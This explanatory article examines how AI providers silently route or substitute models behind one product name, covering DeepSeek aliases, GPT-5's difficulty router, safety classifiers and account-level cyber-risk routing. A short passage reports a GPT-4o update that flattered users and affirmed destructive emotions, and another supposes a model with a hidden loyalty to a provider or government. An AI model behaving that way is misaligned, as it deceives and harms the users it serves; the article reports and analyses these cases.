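# Silent model routing and substitution behind a single AI product name

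## From a product name to the model that answers

A hosted AI service runs language models on the provider's computers. People use it through an app or an API (an interface that lets a developer's program send text and get text back). Either way, they request it by a *product name*, the name a user sees or selects, such as ChatGPT, GPT-5 or Claude Fable 5. A product name looks like the name of one model but often covers several. In the GPT-5 system card, the safety document released with the product in August 2025, OpenAI described several models that all answered as GPT-5: a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a mini version of each for people who had reached their usage limit. Software chose between the fast model and the reasoning model.

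Providers may route simple messages, such as greetings, to smaller models because large ones cost more to run and take longer to reply. The user usually cannot tell from the text which model wrote it. A switch is *silent* if the provider does not show it to the user when it happens, even if a general document mentions that it can happen. *Substitution* means answering with a model other than the one named, whatever the motive.

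### The path of a request

Roughly five steps connect the product name on a request to the text that comes back. Providers order these steps differently and merge some of them. Each step can change the answer even when the visible prompt and every model's *weights* (the numbers set during training) stay the same.

The service first looks up which model the name currently stands for. Some names refer to a *snapshot*, a dated model version that the provider says will not change. Others are *aliases*, which the provider can point at a different snapshot without the user changing anything. On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, moved the name deepseek-flash to a version called DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the price and the way of calling the model did not change. A program that sent the same question the day before and the day after would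 have reached two different models.

Classifiers then score the request. A classifier is a small model or program that sorts text or accounts into categories, such as questions about weapons or users who seem to be underage. A high score can block the request or send it to a *fallback*, a second model that takes over when a classifier flags a request or the user reaches a limit. In November 2026 DeepSeek let developers turn a simple version of this step on or off. When the safety check is on, the service reviews both the input and the output and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. Two developers can therefore send the same question to the same model, and the one with the check on may get a refusal while the other gets an answer.

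If the name covers several models, software called a *router* then chooses which one answers each request. OpenAI's router for GPT-5 bases its choice on signals such as the complexity of the conversation. OpenAI keeps retraining the router, so a question that went to the fast model one month could go to the reasoning model the next.

Once the service has chosen a model, a load balancer spreads the traffic over pools of servers that each hold a copy. The copies should be interchangeable, but the pools can differ in their chips or software. A faulty rule can also cause *misrouting*, where a request goes to a server or model not meant for it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists routing errors and the choice of graphics chip among the things that can alter a model's output. It cites faults at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that affected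 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak in 2025.

Last, the server applies its settings. It puts a *system prompt*, instructions that the user normally does not see, before the user's text. It also sets the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, and limits how much reasoning the model may do before it replies. The system prompt alone can change the answers a lot. Chauvin and colleagues cite Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which ran with altered system prompts three times in 2025 because of rogue employees or bad updates.

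Quantization is a borderline case. It stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model takes less memory and costs less to run. The compressed copy has the same training but not exactly the same weights, and a provider can serve it under the old name. Chauvin and colleagues raise the possibility that a provider could do this quietly, making the model somewhat worse at tasks that users depend on.

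Running the same model on a different chip can change its answer. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and sometimes two candidates have almost equal scores. A tiny difference in rounding between chips can then change which token the model picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that token. Chauvin and colleagues searched for inputs with such near-ties on commercial services and found them easily on most of the services they tested. A changed answer alone is therefore poor evidence of a changed model.

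### Two names that moved

Between May 2024 and April 2026, DeepSeek served eleven successive model versions under the API name deepseek-chat, from V2-0517 to V4-Flash. The name is so general that most developers would have expected the model behind it to change. From August 2025, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner were the same model, with reasoning turned off for the first and on for the second.

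Even a name with a version number can refer to different models over time. DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash referred to three in under five months: a preview in April 2026, a retrained version from 31 July, and V4.1 Flash, a new design, from 10 September. By then DeepSeek had retired the older model, and it described the redirect as a temporary measure for compatibility.

DeepSeek planned the same for the larger V4 Pro. In its launch notice for V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September every request to deepseek-v4-pro would go to V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price, until a V4.1 Pro came out. It also notified API users of the plan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). On 11 September, DeepSeek dropped the plan. It cited user demand and kept V4 Pro available with its billing unchanged, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4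 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a Chinese news report that also lists the prices. The change log records the withdrawal, but readers who rely on the launch notice alone will wrongly believe that V4 Pro requests have gone to Flash since September.

*DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, relays two objections that developers raised on the forum Hacker News before the reversal. One said that people who had validated a workflow on V4 Pro might not want to start testing V4.1 Flash on live customers. The other, who ran education software, complained that each model upgrade changed how closely the system followed its safety instructions and so required a new round of content review.

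DeepSeek responded that Flash was better than V4 Pro because it was faster, cheaper and ahead in tests by several parties. DeepSeek's own published scores mostly support this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, Flash got 90.6 and V4 Pro 87.9. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, V4 Pro did better without tools. It got 42.7, while Flash got 36.8, or 39.1 on the questions without images. Test settings may have differed between the two releases. Still, on these figures, someone who had used V4 Pro for hard questions without web search would have got a weaker model in Flash, though they would have paid far less for it (4 yuan rather than 13.5 per million tokens of output, off-peak).

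In March 2026, OpenAI changed the model menu in ChatGPT without changing the API names. A note of 17 March, preserved in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), announced that the menu would list up to three modes (Instant, Thinking and Pro), depending on the subscription, instead of models. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* describes a dropdown that still offered 5.2, 5.0, o3 and "Latest", which was an alias for 5.4 at the time. A separate panel, "Configure", held the setting that lets ChatGPT switch automatically from Instant to Thinking.

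Eric Hal Schwartz, in TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA*, argued that the change took some control away from users. He wrote that users who picked a model used to get that model, whereas a mode can stand for different models inside the company, and two people looking at identical screens may not be using the same system. He was describing the interface and had not measured anything, but OpenAI's later announcements support his point. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the menu changed again in June, to levels of effort such as Instant, Medium and High. OpenAI also retired GPT-5.2 that month and automatically moved existing conversations to the corresponding GPT-5.5 model. When GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT in October, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option continued to use GPT-6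 Astra.

### Sorting the cases

Whether any of this counts as substitution depends on what the provider said the name meant. GPT-5 was the name of a system, so neither its fast model nor its reasoning model substitutes for the other. The case for substitution is much stronger with deepseek-v4-flash, although DeepSeek had been telling developers since July that the name would get them "the latest version".

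Cases that otherwise look alike can also differ in whether the provider intended the change, whether the user learned of it at the time, and what determined who got it.

| Case | Intended? | Did the user learn of it at the time? | What decided who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT switches from Instant to a reasoning mode | Yes | The setting is visible; the model behind a given answer may not be | Difficulty |
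| A classifier sends a flagged request to a fallback | Yes | Varies by provider | Topic or account |
| GPT-6 Sol for some ChatGPT plans, Luna for others | Yes | Through the release notes | Account (the subscription) |
| A mini model takes over in ChatGPT after a rate limit | Yes | Through the release notes; the model is not in the menu | Usage limit |
| V4.1 Flash answers requests to deepseek-v4-flash | Yes | Developers could, through the change log | Nothing: every request |
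| Server faults at Anthropic in 2025 | No | No; the faults went undetected for weeks | Chance |

A rogue employee may deliberately rewrite a system prompt without the company intending the change. The table records only whether the company intended a change, which is the natural choice for assigning responsibility, but it would group an insider's deliberate act with a software bug.

Announcing a substitution policy does not tell users when a substitution happens. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant Mini would take over for people who had reached their limits on GPT-5.5 Instant, and that, as a fallback, it would not appear in the menu. GPT-5.4 mini had been the fallback for paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking since March, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026). People who read the release notes know that these swaps can happen, but may not know when one has. Schwartz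 writes that a usage limit can lower the level of reasoning without any explicit notice. If he is right, those swaps are silent in the sense used here, even though OpenAI announced the policy. A notice may also not reach the person using the model. DeepSeek wrote to its API users, who are mostly developers, so a pupil using an education app built on DeepSeek's API would hear of a new model only if the app's maker passed the news on.

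A provider might send only a share of requests, written ρ, to the other model. This is *partial substitution*. If the named model scores *a* on a test and the substitute scores *b*, the average score over all requests falls by ρ(*a* − *b*). With the 5.9-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the average falls by 0.59 points. If the provider picks the requests at random, every regular user's average falls by about that much. If it instead always sends the same tenth of its users to the weaker model, those users lose the full 5.9 points and everyone else loses nothing, but the overall average is the same if all users ask equally often. Sending chosen users or topics to a different model, rather than a random share of the traffic, is *selective routing*.

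Outsiders can look for silent routing or substitution with a *black-box audit*, which tests the service using only its inputs and outputs. A provider could also offer *attestation*, a record signed by the hardware of which software, and possibly which weights, it ran.

### Differences other than quality

The models behind a product name differ in more than skill, so substitution affects more than whether customers get value for money. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 designates gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. The card's main summary gives no other model this designation. A borderline question about a pathogen might well get a different answer depending on which model the router sends it to.

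Advice can also change between two versions of a model with the same name. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, then its most-used model in ChatGPT, in both May and June 2026. The June update was aimed at people making decisions, asking for advice or shopping. OpenAI said the model would make better use of a person's location to suggest nearby businesses and would handle product recommendations more coherently. These changes are presumably improvements, but they also affect what a very large number of people are told when they ask what to buy, and the name in the menu stayed the same.

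Political slant can also change, in principle, when a product switches models. Two models that write code equally well can still describe a tax proposal or a border dispute differently, because their developers trained them on different material or gave them different instructions. A user who sees a single product name has no reason to expect the tone to shift between questions.

The most serious possibility is a model with a hidden loyalty, one that someone has trained or instructed to serve an interest other than the user's, such as that of the provider, an advertiser or a government. Nothing in the notices from DeepSeek or OpenAI suggests this. But such a model could be as capable as the one it replaced, so a drop in quality would not reveal it. A provider could also direct particular people to it using the same routers and aliases that now save money on easy questions.

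## Routers that choose a model by difficulty

A difficulty router chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one before either has answered. It uses the request, and sometimes the earlier conversation, to estimate how much better the expensive model would do. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much the provider is willing to spend, the router sends the request to the expensive model.

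### The routing rule

*RouteLLM* (2024) sets out the rule for two models, a strong one and a weak one. Let P(strong wins | *q*) be the estimated probability that the strong model gives the better answer to a request *q*, and let α be a threshold between 0 and 1. Then:

- the strong model answers if P(strong wins | *q*) ≥ α
- the weak model answers if P(strong wins | *q*) < α

When α is 0, every request goes to the strong model. Raising α sends more requests to the weak one, which saves money and usually causes more mistakes.

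In this invented example, a service receives 1,000 requests, and an answer costs 10 cents from the strong model and 1 cent from the weak one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the strong model is right whenever the weak one is. The router sorts the requests into three groups.

| Group | P(strong wins) | Errors if the weak model answers | Errors if the strong model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy requests | 0.02 | 18 | 6 |
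| 250 middling requests | 0.10 | 35 | 10 |
| 150 hard requests | 0.40 | 75 | 15 |

The threshold then fixes both the bill and the error rate:

| α | Requests to the strong model | Bill | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100.00 | 31 (3.1%) |
| 0.05 | 400 | $46.00 | 43 (4.3%) |
| 0.20 | 150 | $23.50 | 68 (6.8%) |
| 0.50 | 0 | $10.00 | 128 (12.8%) |

The first increase in α saves the most money per extra error. Moving α from 0 to 0.05 saves $54 and adds 12 errors, or $4.50 per extra error. Moving it from 0.05 to 0.20 roughly halves the remaining bill but saves only 90 cents per extra error. The last increase saves about 22 cents per extra error.

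Sending a request to the strong model costs an extra *c*ₛ − *c*𝓌 (the difference between the two prices) and prevents a mistake with probability P. If preventing a mistake is worth *V* to the provider, the extra cost is justified when P × *V* ≥ *c*ₛ − *c*𝓌, so the best threshold is α = (*c*ₛ − *c*𝓌)/*V*. With a price gap of 9 cents, an α of 0.05 means that the provider values a prevented mistake at $1.80, and an α of 0.20 means that it values one at 45 cents.

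Users would disagree about *V*. Someone asking whether two medicines interact would put it far above 45 cents, and someone asking for a limerick might put it at zero. A provider that sets a single α for everybody treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The provider and the user also want different thresholds when the user pays a flat subscription. The user's bill is then the same whichever model answers, so the user's only reason to prefer the weak model is that it replies sooner.

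### FrugalGPT, RouteLLM and later research

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) designed *FrugalGPT* around the prices of commercial models, which could differ by a factor of 100. It is a *cascade*, which tries a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one only if the answer looks bad. As *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* describes it, a small language model scores the quality of each answer. If the score clears a threshold, the user gets that answer, and otherwise the request goes to the next model. An optimizer picks the order of the models and the threshold at each stage.

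FrugalGPT cut costs by up to 98% while matching the accuracy of the best single model. The saving was smaller on the HEADLINES benchmark, where FrugalGPT matched GPT-4 at a fifth of the cost, according to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026). When Chen and colleagues kept the cost equal to GPT-4's, accuracy rose by 4%.

Unlike a router that decides in advance, a cascade can judge the weak model's actual answer instead of predicting its quality, but it pays for that answer on every request. In the example above, a cascade that escalated the same 400 requests would cost $50 rather than $46, because the weak model would first answer all 1,000. People with hard questions would also wait for two models in turn. A cascade is cheaper than always using the strong model only if the share of requests it escalates is below 1 − *c*𝓌/*c*ₛ, which is 90% at these prices.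 If the weak model cost half as much as the strong one, the limit would be 50%. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) argues that small models often fail on complex tasks, and that each failure triggers a full call to the large model. It also describes AutoMix, a 2024 cascade that has the small model check its own answer and that cut costs by over 50%.

*RouteLLM* used people's votes to train routers that predict which of two models would win a comparison. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), the training data came from 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from two models, plus 120,000 synthetic examples. The team tried four kinds of router: one that looked for past comparisons with similar questions, one that used matrix methods also used to recommend films, and two language models, one small and one with 8 billion parameters. Because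 much of the training data consists of votes, these routers learn to predict which answer people would prefer, which is not always the correct one.

*RouteLLM*'s savings varied a lot by task. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* reports that it cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on one benchmark but only 1.49 and 1.41 on two others. A router saves the most money when many requests are easy and it identifies them correctly.

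Better algorithms may not improve routing much. In one set of results from *The Routing Plateau* (2026), six routers of different designs score between 0.664 and 0.675 when only accuracy counts, with an uncertainty of up to 0.011 on each score. The second-best, at 0.672, is a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar past requests. When cost gets a small weight, the range widens only slightly, to 0.433–0.454. If simple and elaborate routers do about equally well, the provider's choice of threshold probably affects users more than its choice of algorithm.

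*When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) deals with routers that pick strong models too often, including for questions that a cheaper model would have handled. Users of commercial products tend to suspect that routers pick weak models too often. Both are possible, because a research router minimizes the errors its designers penalize, and a company can penalize different errors.

Most of this research also has to use public prices. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), for example, priced 13 flagship models from eight providers, including GPT-5, at the rates charged by the providers' own APIs and by OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. A company that routes between its own models can use its actual running costs, which outsiders do not know.

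### GPT-5's router

OpenAI added a difficulty router to ChatGPT in August 2025. The GPT-5 system card labels each model in the family and names that model's predecessor.

| Label | Role | Successor to |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Fast model for most questions | GPT-4o |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Replaces gpt-5-main after a usage limit | GPT-4o-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning model for harder questions | o3 |
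| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Replaces gpt-5-thinking after a usage limit | o4-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smaller and faster still, for developers | GPT-4.1-nano |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking with extra computation in parallel | o3 Pro |

ChatGPT used the router. Developers using the API could call the reasoning model or its smaller versions directly, so they knew which one they had requested.

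The router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needs tools, and the user's explicit intent. Users have some control because typing "think hard about this" can send the question to the reasoning model, but someone who doesn't know there are two models has no particular reason to type it.

OpenAI keeps training the router on when users switch models themselves, how often they prefer one response to another, and measured correctness. Users switch only if they suspect a bad answer and know about the other model, so switching data misses other bad answers. Users may also prefer a quick or pleasant answer to a careful one. Correctness is much harder to measure for advice about a divorce than for arithmetic. The card's description of the router gives no threshold or error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI balances the three.

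When users reach a usage limit, the mini models take over regardless of how hard the question is. In June 2026, OpenAI allowed Plus and Go subscribers 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours before the switch, so the 161st question in that period would go to a mini model even if it was hard. Free users could not plan around their limit because it could vary with the market, the state of the system and their own usage.

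### The launch-day failure

The router failed for part of its first day, 7 August 2025. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had not been working and that, as a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". The developer Simon Willison (2025) kept a copy of the post on his blog. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* adds that some queries that should have reached the reasoning model did not.

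People with hard questions got ordinary-looking answers from a model less suited to those questions, with no error message. For those requests, it was as if α had been raised to 1. Altman gave no figures for how many requests the fault affected, and his post is the main evidence that it happened.

He also announced changes to the "decision boundary", the line between questions that go to the fast model and those that go to the reasoning model. In the terms used above, OpenAI changed the threshold or the estimate that the router compares with it. This makes the repair hard to judge from outside, because if GPT-5 seemed smarter on 8 August, the switch might have been working again or the new boundary might have been sending more questions to the reasoning model.

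The fault doesn't explain all of the disappointment either. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune he thought people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4 (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Axios also judged the fast model a much smaller advance than the reasoning model. On that view, a perfectly working router would still have disappointed many people, because it sent most questions to the fast model.

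In the same post, Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering, to make it easier to turn on reasoning manually, and to let Plus users keep GPT-4o. Seven months later, TechRadar described a product in which the main clue to which model was answering was still the delay. A short answer might appear almost at once, or a longer, more structured one might follow a pause.

### The withdrawal for Free and Go users

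On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. They got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI described the change as a way "to maximize choice". But free users could make only one reasoning query a day, while Plus subscribers could make 3,000 a week, according to Pplware's *OpenAI predefine o modelo mais barato para utilizadores gratuitos no ChatGPT*.

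WIRED reported further reasons for the rollback, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The company kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers and said it might bring it back for free users once the technology improved.

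Cost was probably another reason OpenAI removed the router for free users. Shortly after the launch, Altman said the router had raised reasoning use from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Researchers usually measure a router's savings against the cost of sending every query to the strong model. But free users had rarely used the reasoning model before GPT-5, so the router made them more expensive to serve, and removing it saved OpenAI money.

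Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* goes further and calls the change a bet that people would not notice. This is the outlet's interpretation of OpenAI's motives, and no internal document supports it. OpenAI announced the change in a release note, though few free users are likely to read those. Cost and the loss of daily users were both reasons to make the change, and the public evidence cannot show which one drove it. The change also ended the practice of sending messages that showed signs of distress to a reasoning model. OpenAI justified ending it by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety tests.

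### How ChatGPT routes in late 2026

By November 2026, users chose most of what the GPT-5 router had previously decided. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that sets how much the model thinks. The user's subscription and usage limits determine the rest. The table combines information from the help page and the launch of GPT-6.2 on 23 November.

| Plan and selection | Model that answers |
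|---|---|
| Free or Go, with or without the Think button | GPT-5.6 Luna, according to the help page |
| Paid plans, GPT-6 at Instant, Medium, High or Extra High (Plus lacks Extra High) | GPT-6 Sol |
| Pro, Business or Enterprise, GPT-6 at Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
| Paid plans, GPT-6.2 | A version of GPT-6.2 Sol adapted for chat |
| Pro at $200 a month, after the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit | GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium |

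OpenAI's documents conflict on the first row. Its October release notes listed GPT-6 Luna as the model for Free and Go users, but a copy of the help page from 21 November still listed GPT-5.6 Luna, so a free user could not tell from the two documents which model was answering.

The GPT-5 system card said that OpenAI planned to combine its fast and reasoning models into one. This has largely happened for paying users of GPT-6, where the same model answers at every level from Instant to Extra High. The difficulty of a question now affects how long that model reasons. The change began in November 2025, when OpenAI let GPT-5.1 Instant reason a little about harder questions without handing them to another model.

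Some automatic switching remains. ChatGPT Business has a setting called "Higher intelligence", which controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking when the user has selected Instant. Plus and Pro subscribers could still choose in June whether Instant switched to Medium automatically, but they no longer have the setting on the web. In September, OpenAI let ChatGPT's voice mode use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or work through harder questions. Since April, ChatGPT has also answered some common factual questions faster when it has a high-confidence answer ready. Users can turn off these "Fast answers". OpenAI did not name the model behind them in its announcement.

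Even when a service offers one model at several thinking levels, OpenAI can change how long the model thinks at each level. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking, Standard and Light, saying that users preferred faster responses. The update also reduced the Extended setting by mistake, so users who chose it got less reasoning from the same model under the same label for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

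The model listed as "GPT-6.2" in ChatGPT's menu is a variant of GPT-6.2 Sol that OpenAI adapted for everyday conversation, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2*. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Work (OpenAI's agent for longer tasks) and Codex (its programming tool) kept their existing models. Results from testing GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex therefore may not hold for GPT-6.2 in chat.

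Usage limits may soon have more effect on which model answers. From December 2026, advanced reasoning in chat will share one allowance with Work and Codex for Plus, Pro and Business users, according to ifanr's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026). Instant chat is exempt. OpenAI already warns that ChatGPT may continue with another available model once a user reaches a thinking limit. If that stays true under the shared allowance, a user who uses it up on a long programming job could have a hard question later that day answered by a different model.

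### The case for routing and the objections

Most people do not want to study a list of models. Altman called ChatGPT's old menu a "very confusing mess", and the usage figures support this. Before GPT-5, Plus subscribers were paying for access to reasoning models, yet reasoning use among them was 7%, and the router more than tripled it. This is the best evidence that automatic choice gives people something they would not have found on their own, although neither Altman nor OpenAI said how many of the additional reasoned answers were better than fast ones would have been.

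Besides saving time and money, routing lets a provider keep older models in use. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman that an old model can still answer questions about facts that stay the same for years. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, said a company can upgrade one model in a routed system without retraining the rest. Both expected routing to last. Another researcher, Aiden Chaoyang He, expected companies to alternate between routing among specialized models and merging them into one. OpenAI's course since then fits that prediction rather well.

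Unpredictability is the main drawback for users, since small differences in wording or habits can change which model answers, as TechRadar points out. A worse possibility, which You suspected but could not confirm, is that GPT-5 sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined answers that contradicted each other. Users who know about the router can reduce the uncertainty by switching it off. In spring 2026, TechRadar described the automatic setting as on by default for ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI wrote in a note that it would be on for people whose last chat had used Auto.

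The routing rule also assumes that one model is stronger than the other at everything, but many users disagree. A Reddit user whom Willison quoted accepted that GPT-5 was better at reasoning and code but relied on GPT-4o for creative work, roleplay and "emotional nuance". Routing those requests to GPT-5 would be a mistake for this user, and an accuracy test would not detect it. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 show a similar split. Clubic reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 followed difficult instructions more often than GPT-6 (78.1% of the time versus 62.5%) but succeeded less often when users legitimately asked it to depart from its default behaviour (48.6% versus 60.6%).

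Providers also have an incentive to choose the cheaper model. Raising α saves money on every request that moves, and each user sees only their own answers. In the invented example, raising α from 0.05 to 0.20 cuts the bill by almost half and leaves the correctness of 975 of the 1,000 answers unchanged. A provider could do this without changing a model, a name or a price. The record of GPT-5 does not show that OpenAI did this. Its router increased the use of the expensive model, and when OpenAI wanted to reverse that for free users, it removed the feature and announced the removal. But the threshold is secret, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

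Sometimes the customer has the same incentive. In June 2026, OpenAI offered administrators of Enterprise workspaces a setting that sent the Auto router's reasoning requests to the smaller Thinking mini, which used no credits. Employees could still select the full reasoning model if their workspace allowed it. Those who stayed on Auto might well not have known that their employer had chosen the smaller model for them.

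## Routers that choose a model by topic or account

Providers also switch models for reasons other than difficulty. If a message mentions a software vulnerability, a virus or a suicidal thought, the provider may want a different model to answer it, usually one that would be less useful to an attacker or more careful with someone in distress. The provider may deliberately choose a model that is worse at the task.

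### From a score to a switch

When a classifier's score for a request passes a threshold, the fallback model answers. The classifier may check more than the user's message. For Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A request to summarize a web page can therefore trigger the fallback because of text on the page that the user didn't write.

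A provider can also score accounts by adding up what the classifier has found in a person's recent requests. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, OpenAI reasoned that serious cyberattacks are long campaigns, so it could judge the risk better from a whole operation than from single actions. Scanning a network, for instance, is routine work for a security team but also an early step in many break-ins.

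If dangerous requests are rare, most flagged requests will be harmless even when the classifier is good. Suppose that 0.1% of requests are dangerous, and that the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

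Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests, or about 9%, are dangerous. In general, let π be the share of requests that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of flagged requests that are dangerous = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

Catching every dangerous request (*s* = 100%) would raise this share only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

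A second check can reduce *f*. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex combines a broad detector, tuned to miss little, with a classifier that reasons about the content. Suppose that a second check in the example above kept 95% of the flagged dangerous requests and cleared 90% of the flagged harmless ones. The system would still flag about 90 dangerous and 100 harmless requests, so nearly half of its flags would be right, but it would miss ten dangerous requests instead of five.

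A threshold can be reasonable even if most of the requests it flags are harmless. With a single check, the provider switches about 10.5 harmless users to a different model for each dangerous request it diverts. That may be justified if the dangerous answer could help someone make a weapon and the harmless users lose little, but it is harder to justify if the same users lose out every day.

A classifier with a low average error rate can still flag some users' harmless requests far more often than others'. If 2% of harmless requests come from security work and the classifier flags 40% of those, it can flag 0.2% of the rest and still average about 1%. Suppose the provider restricts any account with five flags in its last 100 requests. If the errors are independent, an ordinary user will almost never reach five, while an engineer who sends only harmless security requests will have about 40.

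### Emotional messages in ChatGPT

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that moved emotional messages in ChatGPT from the model the user had selected, such as GPT-4o, to a variant of GPT-5 or a reasoning model. The Decoder reported that users got no notice when this happened. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield wrote that users also could not turn the routing off, and described Reddit threads full of complaints. Many came from paying subscribers who wanted to stay with the model they had picked, including one who said the model menu was basically for show.

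The switching became known on 27 September, when a user posted on X about data that ChatGPT had sent with its answers. The data named a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented. Users also saw the name of a second model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to handle prompts that might be asking for something illegal.

In a public response reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" for sensitive and emotional topics. He compared it to the existing router for difficult questions. He said the system routed messages individually and switched models only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

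This is weak notice, since people have to suspect a switch before they ask about it. Turley's statement also leaves open whether the model that answers "which model are you?" is the one that answered the previous message. If the router chooses a model for each message, it may not be.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) is the most detailed outside account. Lex, a pseudonymous user, published it the day after the discovery. Lex collected 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, which Lex called "Nexus", and used a locally run DeepSeek model to help analyse them. The accompanying data recorded an "auto-switcher" and named the model that had answered. In one pair of messages, GPT-5 answered when Lex asked ChatGPT to distil its last reply, but gpt-5-chat-safety answered when Lex wrote "That's amazing, Nexus" before a similar instruction.

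From this, Lex concluded that any emotional or persona-based message would trigger the router, and called the evidence irrefutable. The evidence is weaker than that, because the two messages came at different points in a conversation, the second added both praise and a name, and Lex reports only one such pair. A better test would have been to send each wording many times in new conversations. The analysis was also based on what the messages that triggered a switch had in common, so it cannot show how many similar messages stayed with the original model. The prompts had been meant for GPT-5's automatic mode, so they are not direct evidence about GPT-4o.

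If the data are genuine, they show that the router sometimes reacted to harmless affection. That is consistent with Turley's wording, because a cheerful message to a persona could count as emotional. It fits less well with OpenAI's earlier blog post of 2 September, which presented the routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a description that covers far fewer messages. Someone who had read that post would have had little reason to expect OpenAI to reroute a user for a compliment.

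OpenAI had reason to treat GPT-4o differently. In spring 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the model so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. Some of the people most attached to GPT-4o may have been among those OpenAI most wanted to protect. But neither Turley's statement nor Lex's data gives an error rate, so it is impossible to say how many people in distress the router helped for each person it merely annoyed.

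### GPT-5.3-Codex and the flagged accounts

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, and one safeguard OpenAI added as a result sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that people who chose GPT-5.3-Codex might therefore get answers from GPT-5.2 if they were doing security work or anything the automated detectors could mistake for it.

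At first OpenAI applied the measure mainly to accounts. The system card describes a running risk total for each account, with strikes and expert reviews. Users who often did high-risk work that could serve either attack or defence, such as large-scale scanning, had to verify their identity to keep the advanced capabilities. On its developer page, OpenAI told affected users that they could "regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex" by verifying, so they could apparently lose the model for all requests, including those unrelated to security.

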